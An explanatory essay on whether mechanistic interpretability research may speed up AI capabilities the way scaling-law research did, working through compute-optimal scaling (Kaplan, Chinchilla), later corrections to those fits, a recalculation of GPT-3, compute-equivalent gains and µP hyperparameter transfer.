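# Scaling Laws and Mechanistic Interpretability: How Far One Predicts the Capability Spillover of the Other

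## What is being compared, and what would count as spillover

Scaling laws and mechanistic interpretability are areas of research on neural networks, the systems behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how well a language model will perform from its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the computation used to train it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network's internal parts interact to produce its behaviour. People concerned about the safety of advanced AI contributed to both. Scaling-law research also made strong models cheaper to train, and some people expect interpretability research to do the same.

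### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During pretraining, developers split an enormous collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run the model over them. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely.

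Pretraining minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. The loss at a single position is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 50%, 2.30 if it gave 10%, and zero if it gave 100%. Although the loss only measures next-token prediction, developers care about it because a model with a lower average loss is usually also better at answering questions or writing code.

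Before a training run, developers choose the size of the model, the amount and kind of data, the architecture (how the parts connect) and the learning rate (how much each update changes the parameters). In later stages of training, they may also have to design a reward. A bad choice of any of these training settings is expensive on a large run, and there is no money for a second attempt, so developers want to know the outcome in advance. They can estimate it with a scaling law by training a series of small models, plotting the losses, fitting a curve and extending it.

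Scaling laws are most useful for deciding how to split a compute budget between model size and training data. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a fixed budget determines the product of size and data but not the split between them. The split that gives the lowest loss is called the compute-optimal allocation. An influential 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. A developer with a hundred times more compute, for example, should train a model ten times larger on ten times more text. Scaling research typically produces findings like this one, numbers that a developer can use to plan the next training run.

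### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Developers design the training process. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that they do not need to understand what the network has learned, and almost never do. They can, however, inspect its activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a token. Reading these one artificial neuron at a time, as early researchers tried to do, works badly because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things.

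Interpretability researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations, usually spread over many neurons, that represents a recognisable concept. If the activations shift along one direction whenever the text is in French, whatever its topic, that direction is a feature for French.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a well-known example, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer (the architecture of nearly all current language models) does modular addition. This is the arithmetic of clock faces, on which nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. The network used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, in effect turning each number into an angle on a circle and combining the angles, whereas a person would add and carry. Sharkey and colleagues cite this as an example of how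 alien a network's solution can be even for simple problems, since nobody understood the method until after the network had found it.

Reverse engineering is one of two general approaches to such work. A researcher first breaks the network into parts, then forms hypotheses about what each part does and tests them. One tool for the first step is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's activations as a few active features from a very large set. If a layer produces 4,000 numbers for every token, a sparse autoencoder might replace them with 50 active features from a list of 100,000. A researcher who collects all the passages that activate one of these features may find that they all concern bridges. The finding is then a label for that feature, such as "bridges".

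The other way starts from a concept and searches for where the network represents it. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations. To test whether a model represents whether a statement is true, a researcher can record its activations on a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, fit the classifier, and try it on new statements. If the probe sorts those correctly, the activations contain the information. This doesn't show that the model uses it, because a probe detects only a correlation. Researchers can get stronger evidence by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations, or removing one, while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. If a model answers an English question in French after someone adds the French direction, that is fairly good evidence that the direction matters.

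### Spillover and its size

Capability spillover is an increase in what AI systems can do, or a fall in the cost of making them do it, that results from research done for another purpose, such as safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call much the same thing "capabilities externalities". They imagine a researcher who can raise a safety score either without making the model more capable or in a way that also adds capability. The added capability is the externality. Their examples include training language models on user preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so a model that fits their preferences better will tend to be smarter. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard the effect of added capability on safety as mixed, and "spillover" is likewise a neutral term.

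Gross and counterfactual spillover can differ a great deal. Suppose a safety team publishes a technique that cuts the cost of training to a third, and a commercial laboratory would have published the same technique six months later. The gross spillover is the whole saving, for everyone who ever uses the technique. The counterfactual spillover is the part that would not have happened, or not so soon, without the safety team, which here means six months of savings. An experiment can measure the gross effect, but the counterfactual effect depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, so any figure for it deserves less confidence.

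For the gross effect there is a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, needed one because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a knowledge test are not comparable. They asked how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement, and called the ratio the compute-equivalent gain. With invented figures:

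- Without the method, 10²¹ operations buy a test score of 60%, and 5 × 10²¹ operations buy 70%.
- With the method, 10²¹ operations already buy 70%, so the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

The same ratio also gives the saving, since the method reaches 70% with a fifth of the compute. Hernandez and Brown made a similar comparison across generations of networks in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. Hardware improvements at the rate of Moore's law would have cut the cost of compute by a further factor of about 11 over the same years.

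This unit can mislead. The size of a gain depends on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text, and found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gains also do not simply multiply. When the same team combined the improvements they had tested one by one, the joint gain was little more than a third of the product of the separate gains. And a gain can be confined to one kind of task. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human examples and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions but no gain on many other language benchmarks. They worked from other people's published results, so their individual figures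 are rough.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that moving from the 2020 rule for splitting compute to the 2022 rule was equivalent to increasing compute about 3.7-fold, assuming developers had really been following the older rule. They also cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 3.7-fold gain equals about eleven months of budget growth. This figure does not account for the chance that someone else would soon have corrected the older rule.

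### The inference, and three claimed differences

The case for expecting spillover from interpretability rests on an analogy with scaling laws. Scaling-law research was adjacent to safety, in that people with safety concerns did part of it, and it ended up helping developers train better models for the same money. Interpretability is also adjacent to safety, and people who understand a machine can generally improve it more easily, so the argument is that interpretability will spill over too. Because there is only one precedent, the strength of this argument depends on how closely interpretability resembles scaling-law research in the respects that made that research useful to developers.

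Those who doubt the comparison point to three differences between scaling laws and interpretability. Scaling laws describe the loss, which pretraining minimises, so researchers measure the same quantity that developers want to improve. Developers can also use scaling laws to decide how large a model to train, and on how much text, for a given budget. Finally, scaling laws are cheap to apply, because once someone has paid for the series of small training runs, any developer can use the result with a pocket calculator.

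Findings about circuits and features seem to lack all of this. A person who completely understands the modular-addition network's circuit can explain why it gets the right answers, but still doesn't know what learning rate to choose, how much data to buy or how many layers the next model should have. The same is true of a feature for bridges, because both findings describe a mechanism without specifying any training settings. To get from either description to a better model, somebody would have to think of a training change it suggests and then pay for experiments to see if the change works.

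The field's definition doesn't exclude that step, though. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly by what people can do with the knowledge, such as designing better networks. They list better training among the field's goals, but they also say the field has a long way to go on most of them. So any lack of spillover so far has two possible explanations.

On the structural view, interpretability has low spillover because of the kind of knowledge it produces. It explains what a particular trained network does, but developers need guidance on the process that produces the network. More and better explanations would not change this.

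On the maturity view, spillover has been low so far only because the methods are still weak. Tools that explain little about a network are of little use for either safety or performance. If they improve enough to show how a model works, developers will also use them to find and fix what it does badly.

### Putting the question to particular findings

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) attempted something close to a statistical test for spillover in *Safetywashing*, a study of how far standard safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. The title refers to passing off capability gains as safety gains. They collected several dozen language models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models. They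 used each model's position on this component as its capabilities score. For each safety benchmark, they then computed the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capabilities score.

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. A test of knowledge about ethics correlated with it at 82%, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, at 81%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Several tests of social bias had low correlations. On sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, more capable models did worse (−67%). The choice of metric could decide the result. One standard measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, and another at 20%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures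 are out of date. Ren and colleagues' observation that intuitive arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would be entangled with capability has held up better, and it also applies to the three differences above, which are themselves intuitive arguments.

But the method cannot be applied to research on model internals. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, which includes interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks. Even with such a benchmark, a correlation across models would show whether more capable models are easier to interpret. The question about spillover is whether interpreting models helps anyone build more capable ones. A benchmark could have no correlation with capability even if the research behind it led to a better architecture.

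Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend a more direct check, applying a safety method to a model and measuring how both its safety and its general capabilities change. This check suits techniques such as steering. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and controlling models through their activations, argues in a short self-assessment that the technique does not broadly improve general capabilities, because it adjusts only the model's behaviour and leaves the underlying model fixed. This argument is reasonable, but it is not a measurement, and it does not address what a developer might learn from the paper about training the next model.

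What remains is to follow individual findings from the research paper to the training run. Four questions do most of the work.

1. What did the researchers measure? It may be the loss itself, or a score on some task, or a fact about the inside of a network that has no obvious bearing on either.

2. Which training setting did the finding change? An answer has to name the setting, and there should be a developer, or at least an experiment, that changed it because of the finding. A citation in the introduction of a later paper is weak evidence, since researchers cite many things that they would have managed without.

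3. What did it cost to derive the finding, and what does it cost to apply it? The two can lie far apart, and the cost of applying has parts of its own. Davidson and colleagues separate the one-time cost of preparing a model from the running cost of using it. Asking a model to reason step by step needs no extra training, for instance, but they put the cost of each answer at about ten times what it was. A finding that demands a new research project for every new model is a much less attractive purchase than a formula.

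4. How much was gained that would not have come anyway? Where a compute-equivalent gain exists, it should come with the scale and the task at which someone measured it. Then there is the subtraction. Developers try out a great many changes to architecture and training without any theory of why they might work, and some of them would have hit on the same improvement by trial and error. If two groups arrive at it within a few months of each other, most of the gross gain drops out.

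## Scaling laws: from a fitted curve to a rule for spending compute

Researchers were fitting curves to the performance of neural networks well before anyone used such a curve to plan a large training run. In the most extensive early study, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger subsets of the same data. In each field, the error fell as a power law in the amount of data, so each doubling of the data cut the error by the same percentage.

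The exponents were smaller in magnitude than theory suggested. At the theoretical value of −0.5, quadrupling the data halves the error. For translation, the measured exponent was about −0.128, so halving the error takes about 225 times the data. Better architectures lowered the curve but did not make it steeper.

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu thought developers could use such curves to debug models, set accuracy targets and decide whether to collect more data. These suggestions were sensible but not very specific. The researchers had varied the amount of data and looked for the model that suited each amount, so their curves did not show how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data.

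### The 2020 rule and GPT-3

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, took up the trade-off at OpenAI. They trained transformers with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found a power law for each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

- Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95.
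- Doubling the data multiplies it by about 0.94.
- Doubling the compute, if the developer splits it well, multiplies it by about 0.97.

The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer network of similar size. Developers could therefore focus more on how large the model should be than on its depth and width.

Kaplan and colleagues looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss at each compute budget. The best size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is the compute. Ten times the compute calls for about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens (usually quoted as 5.5 and 1.8). By these exponents, a developer should train a very large model and stop long before its loss levels off. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Unlike the Baidu curves, this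 result gave developers a rule for choosing the model size and the number of training tokens, which every developer has to set.

Kaplan and colleagues also warned that the rule would eventually break down. Under it, data grows so slowly with compute that the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the lowest loss that so little data allows. They put that point at roughly 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their laws to fail there or earlier. That seemed far beyond the models in their experiments, but GPT-3, which OpenAI announced a few months later, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train.

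GPT-3 is the clearest case of the 2020 rule influencing a model's size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, gives its size as 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its type. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Most of the ten people who wrote the scaling paper also worked on GPT-3, and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) calls the law influential in setting the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

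OpenAI did not follow the rule exactly when it built GPT-3. Gundlach and colleagues restate the rule in terms of total compute, and at GPT-3's budget their formula gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. OpenAI built a model a third of that size and trained it on three times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had remarked that hardware constraints usually lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than would be optimal, which may be what happened here. GPT-3 matches the direction of the advice better than its exact numbers. Others went further in the same direction. For example, Megatron-Turing NLG, from 2022, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

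### The dispute over publishing

The 2020 paper is framed in terms of performance and efficiency, but it came from a group with close ties to AI safety. Dario Amodei, who guided the project, had led safety research at OpenAI. The acknowledgements thank Paul Christiano, who then led OpenAI's alignment work, and Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability. Amodei had earlier co-written an influential safety research agenda with both of them. In 2021 Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and their co-author Tom Brown left with Olah and others to found Anthropic, which describes itself as a safety-focused company. For people concerned about safety, a reliable forecast of what more compute will achieve is valuable even apart from any gain in performance or efficiency.

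Critics charge that publishing the forecast sped up the whole field by giving any company with enough money a reason to expect that a larger model would be a better one. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives this some support by attributing the trend towards larger and larger models to the 2020 result.

The usual reply is that scaling would have come anyway, and the evidence for this is fairly good, at least for the curves themselves. Baidu had published power laws in 2017 and called for continued growth in computing. Kaplan and colleagues also mention another group's work, which modelled the effect of data and model size together. Part of that work, which appeared after Kaplan's group had finished its own, made similar predictions.

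The reply is weaker on timing, because the Baidu paper had been public for two years and nobody had trained a model of 175 billion parameters. But the critics also fail to separate doing the research from publishing it. OpenAI could have used an unpublished law to plan GPT-3, and competitors would then have learned much the same thing from GPT-3's success. Because similar results appeared so close together, publication seems more likely to have moved other laboratories forward by months than by years. This is a guess about a counterfactual, so no measurement can confirm it.

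The allocation rule that the field took from the paper was wrong, so laboratories that followed it wasted part of their compute.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revisited how to split a compute budget and trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways.

In the first, they trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each, then found which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. For a single budget, plotting loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve. Models to the left of the lowest point are too small, and models to the right are too large and have seen too little text. The lowest point marks the best size for that budget, and a line through the lowest points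 of all nine curves gives the rule.

The third method fits a single formula to all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss of an ideal model, which is above zero because even an ideal model cannot predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the added loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the added loss from its limited data. The five constants E, A, B, α and β come from the experiments.

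The formula also shows why a fixed compute budget has a best split between parameters and tokens. Because C is about 6ND, adding parameters means training on fewer tokens, so the first penalty can only shrink if the second grows. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero puts the minimum where α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. Since α and β turn out to be similar, the two penalties are about equal in a compute-optimal model. The best model size then grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which is close to the square root of C, and the best amount of data also grows roughly as the square root of C.

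All three methods gave roughly this answer, with exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 rule. In practice, this means training on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that standard, the large models of the time were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

DeepMind could test this because it already had Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. For Gopher's compute budget, the three methods predicted a best size between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. On BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also did better on TruthfulQA,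 scoring 43.6% to Gopher's 29.5% when the models saw no worked examples. TruthfulQA is one of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues later found to correlate with general capability.

The comparison was imperfect. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into parameter updates, and a slightly different mix of text. Because it was trained on four times as much text, that text was also more likely to include test material, though Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on tests where they thought this was less of a concern. There were also only two runs of this size. Still, the gap is large, the prediction came before the run, and later work by other groups has supported the rule. Chinchilla was also four times smaller than Gopher, which makes it much cheaper to run, a benefit that a comparison of training compute leaves out.

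### Why the two fits disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate. Developers normally lower it gradually over the course of training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their runs, so the shorter runs stopped while the rate was still high. This was a plausible explanation, but Porian and colleagues found that it accounts for little of the gap. In over 900 training runs, they first reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected one thing at a time, watching the exponent for model size. On one of their two data sets it moved as follows:

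1. With the 2020 set-up, the exponent was 0.84, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size, the number of tokens processed per update.

2. Kaplan and colleagues had left the network's last layer, which turns activations into predictions, out of their compute count. Including it lowered the exponent to 0.71. In the smallest models the omission had hidden most of the compute.

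3. Training starts with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero. The 2020 warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best total training time for many of the small models. Matching the warm-up to the size of the model brought the exponent to 0.60.

4. Matching the later decay of the learning rate to the length of each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, only took it to 0.57.

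5. Choosing the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size, along with one other optimiser setting, took it to 0.50, even with no decay at all.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, gave a simpler explanation, which is that Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the parameters in the embedding table. This table holds a list of numbers for each token in a language model's vocabulary. It is a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but it can be most of a very small model's. When Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to simulate models in the 2020 size range and left out the embeddings, the exponent came out at 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

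The two explanations overlap but don't fully agree. Porian and colleagues say that Pearce and Song missed the warm-up problem and therefore reproduced the adjusted figure of 0.73 but not the original 0.88. The difference is minor for someone planning a training run, since both accounts trace the error to how small models were counted or trained. An exponent of 0.73 caused no problems at scales near those of the experiments, but over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, using 0.73 instead of the correct 0.50 makes the recommended model about eight times too large.

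The 2022 paper also contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart by reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had published for the third method did not fit these points. They implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used. One cause, which the DeepMind team confirmed, was that the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. The other was that the published constants were rounded. Cutting β from 0.2849 to 0.28 changes the data penalty by about 13% for a data set of 100 billion tokens.

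The corrected formula is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and its best ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. Developers who used the 20-to-1 rule were therefore unaffected. The correction matters a good deal more to anyone who wants to know how much compute the rule saves.

### GPT-3, recalculated

GPT-3 is a convenient example because its size and data are public. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, its training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, C is 120 times the square of N, so the same budget pays for about 51 billion parameters and 1.03 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives these losses:

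| Split | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
| Same compute, 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1.03 trillion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 0.091 | 0.084 | 1.992 |
| Same loss, less compute | 40 billion | 800 billion | 1.92 × 10²³ | 0.099 | 0.092 | 2.008 |
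| The 2020 formula to the letter | 510 billion | 100 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.041 | 0.196 | 2.05 |

GPT-3 has too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on, so its data penalty is much larger than its size penalty. Moving compute from size to data adds 0.032 to the size penalty and takes 0.048 off the data penalty, so the loss falls by 0.016. That is less than 1%, but loss falls so slowly with compute that even a small improvement would otherwise take a lot more of it. In the third row, a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens matches GPT-3's loss with 1.92 × 10²³ operations, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.6. After training, the smaller model would also need less than a quarter of GPT-3's compute to process each token.

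With the uncorrected constants, the gain would have been about 2.4. Even the corrected figure is approximate. The constants come from DeepMind's text and tokenization, so OpenAI would have measured different losses from those in the table. The individual constants are also uncertain, and the standard error of the constant 2085.43 is more than half its value.

The last row matters most for judging the size of the spillover. If OpenAI had applied the 2020 formula exactly, the loss would have been about 2.05, which a good split reaches with less than a fifth of the compute. So at the same budget, the 2022 rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of either 1.6 or about 5.5, depending on what the developer would have done without it.

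### How large the gain was beside others

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3.7 for the change of rule depends on the same assumption. They calculated it from DeepMind's formula, without running an experiment. They compared a developer who follows the 2020 formula strictly with one who splits compute optimally, both with a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they use to represent 2023. They say it is unclear which recipe many developers were using, and the table shows that GPT-3 did not follow the 2020 formula closely.

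They also used the rounded, uncorrected constants. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the same calculation gives about 2.4, which is equivalent to about seven months of growth in compute budgets rather than eleven.

Their other estimates put this figure in proportion. In one set of experiments they took a small transformer and changed one component at a time, measuring how much compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes made little difference:

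- The choice among common learning-rate schedules had almost no effect.
- Newer activation functions (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) and newer ways of telling the model where each token stands in the text brought small gains.
- Normalisation, which keeps the activations in a workable range, and the choice of optimiser did more, but each was still worth less than a factor of two.

In another set, which compared transformers with LSTMs, the transformer's advantage grew with scale because its loss fell faster with compute (an exponent of 0.093, against 0.067 for the LSTM). This qualifies the earlier finding by Hestness and colleagues that better architectures lower the curve without changing its slope. Extending the comparison to the 2023 budget gives a 352-fold gain from switching to transformers, even if they split their compute by the 2020 rule.

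That number calls for considerable caution. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers nearly five orders of magnitude of compute. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold total for all improvements could range from about 500-fold to about 36,000-fold. The ranking of the contributions is less sensitive to that difference. The change of architecture contributes the most, at 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale, followed by the better split of compute at about 16%, and everything else they counted makes up the rest.

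Scaling laws therefore saved more compute than most single improvements to the transformer. But they reduced training compute by a factor somewhere between 1.6 and 5.5, which makes the precedent smaller than its reputation suggests. The transformer itself saved far more, and it came from Google researchers working on machine translation. The 2022 correction also came from outside safety research. A rival laboratory found it, and some of what it corrected was advice from the paper with the safety connections.

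An efficiency ratio may miss the larger effect of scaling laws, however, which is to make large training runs less risky. When a power law holds over many orders of magnitude, a company can infer that a much more expensive model will probably be better, and can check this before paying for it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI did so. OpenAI fitted a power law with a constant term to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. It made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results. According to the report, such predictions matter because extensive tuning is not feasible on a run of that size. They do not reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss, but the lower risk presumably encouraged larger budgets. Nobody has estimated by how much.

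### Deriving a law, applying it, and what loss leaves out

Deriving a scaling law takes a lot of compute for an academic group. Hestness and colleagues used roughly 50 years of GPU time, spread over many processors. Porian and colleagues used between 1.5 and 3 × 10²⁰ operations for each fit. Tuning the batch size and learning rate took another 2 × 10²⁰, though they later calculated that a fifteenth of that would have been enough. Still, one of Porian and colleagues' fits took only between a two-thousandth and a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. The better split in the worked example would have saved 1.23 × 10²³ operations on that one model, enough for hundreds of such fits.

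Applying the law costs nothing. A developer with 10²⁴ operations divides by 120, takes the square root and gets a model of about 91 billion parameters, to be trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. No knowledge of the network's insides is necessary, and the person doing the sum doesn't have to understand why the law holds. (Kaplan and colleagues did not know why either. They compared their laws to the ideal gas law and hoped that someone would find the theory underneath.)

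The calculation is reliable only to the extent that the developer's set-up matches the one used to fit the law. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the text is of higher quality. Another group found a higher ratio than DeepMind's and credited improvements in its models, but Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements and got DeepMind's ratio again. A careful developer will therefore repeat the fit on its own data. The learning rate also has to suit the size of the model, which a separate theory addresses. Even so, refitting follows a known procedure and takes little compute compared with the training run it guides.

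These scaling laws describe loss, which is not the same as capability. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the smooth fall in loss could hide what look like qualitative changes in capability, just as the smooth growth of an economy doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. Porian and colleagues list the same limitation and call predicting capabilities from small models an important open problem. Chinchilla, for example, had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large and varied collection of text, and it did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. But it did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic, and no scaling law for loss could have predicted which subjects these would be.

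According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget, and developers deliberately train many models on far more text to get small models that are cheap to run. In 2026 the ratio is therefore a reference point for planning rather than a target.

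## Hyperparameter transfer: a theory of activations that sets the learning rate

A scaling law for loss doesn't specify what learning rate to use. If the rate is too high, training can diverge, meaning the loss shoots up and doesn't recover. If it is too low, training is slow and wastes compute. Much tuning on a large model would take too much compute, so developers would like to tune a small model and copy the result to the large one, which is called hyperparameter transfer.

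When networks are set up in the usual way, the best learning rate for a small one does not work for a much larger one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI, 2022) showed this with simple image classifiers. As their width rose from 256 to 8,192 neurons per hidden layer, the best learning rate fell by roughly a factor of ten. The widest network performed very badly or diverged when trained at the narrowest one's best rate. The best rate for transformers also shifted with width.

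Yang and colleagues' remedy is the maximal update parametrization, or µP, a rule for changing the initial weights and the learning rate as a network gets wider. They wanted tuning to take less compute, so µP is not a case of spillover from safety research. But they derived it from a theory of how activations behave inside the network, so it is a good test of the claim that understanding a network's internals cannot specify a training setting.

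### From the size of a sum to a learning rate

A neuron in a hidden layer multiplies each activation it receives by a weight and adds up the products. If the previous layer has n neurons, the sum has n terms. Random terms with an average of zero mostly cancel, so their sum grows only as √n, while the sum of terms that tend to have the same sign grows as n.

Both cases occur in training. The initial weights are random, so their products with the activations mostly cancel. Training calculates the updates from the activations that the layer received, so when similar activations come in again, the updates tend to push the neuron's sum in one direction, and their combined effect grows in proportion to n.

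Yang and colleagues set three requirements that a network should meet at any width:

1. The typical size of an activation stays constant.
2. The network's output does not grow with width.
3. All weights change as much as they can without making training diverge.

The third requirement rules out a tiny learning rate, which would keep a wide network stable by leaving parts of it almost untrained.

The rule for hidden layers follows from these requirements. The initial products add up to about √n times the size of one weight, so the initial weights must be about 1/√n in size. The effects of an update add up in proportion to n, so each weight may move by only about 1/n. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales updates so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. Under Adam, the learning rate for hidden layers must therefore be proportional to 1/n.

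For example, suppose a hidden layer receives 256 activations, each of size about 1. With initial weights of about 1/16, a neuron's sum is about √256 × 1/16 = 1. At a learning rate of 0.001, an Adam update moves each weight by about 0.001. If all 256 changes push the same way, the sum moves by about 0.26. Now a developer widens the network fourfold, so that the layer receives 1,024 activations:

- The initial weights must be half as large, because √1,024 × 1/32 = 1.
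- At the old learning rate, one update could move the sum by 1.02, as much as the whole activation. A quarter of the old rate, 0.00025, brings the movement back to 0.26.

The same reasoning gives a rule for each type of weight. For a network four times as wide, the settings change by these factors:

| Weights | Initial size, standard | Initial size, µP | Adam learning rate, standard | Adam learning rate, µP |
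|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (token embeddings) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Output | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

The standard set-up shrinks the hidden layers' initial weights correctly but does not adjust their learning rate for width. Lowering the rate for the whole network would not fix this, because the embeddings need the same rate at every width and would learn very little at a rate low enough for the other layers. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the widest transformer in the standard set-up, even with a tuned learning rate, did worse than a µP transformer of the same width.

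µP only gives ratios, so a developer still has to find a good learning rate for the small model by trial and error.

### The test on GPT-3

The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Yang and colleagues tuned a model of width 256, with about 40 million parameters, by trying 467 random combinations of the learning rate, the scale of the initial weights and four other settings. About a fifth of these runs diverged. The runs processed about eleven times as many tokens in total as the large model would. But the small model was 168 times smaller, so the search used about 7% as much compute as training the large one.

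They then trained the large model once with these settings. Its loss on held-out text was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 72.0% without worked examples, compared with 66.7% for the run with the original settings. Across most tasks, it was comparable to the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI had trained all sizes of GPT-3 on the same number of tokens, so this corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of a little under two.

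That figure probably overstates µP's benefit, because the two runs differed in other ways. The run with the original settings mistakenly used an older method of encoding token positions. The µP run diverged repeatedly in 16-bit arithmetic, so the team switched it to the more precise 32-bit format, but they lacked the resources to repeat the comparison run in that format. The µP run also lowered its learning rate on a different schedule. The experiment shows that settings from a small model can work very well on one 168 times larger, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from µP.

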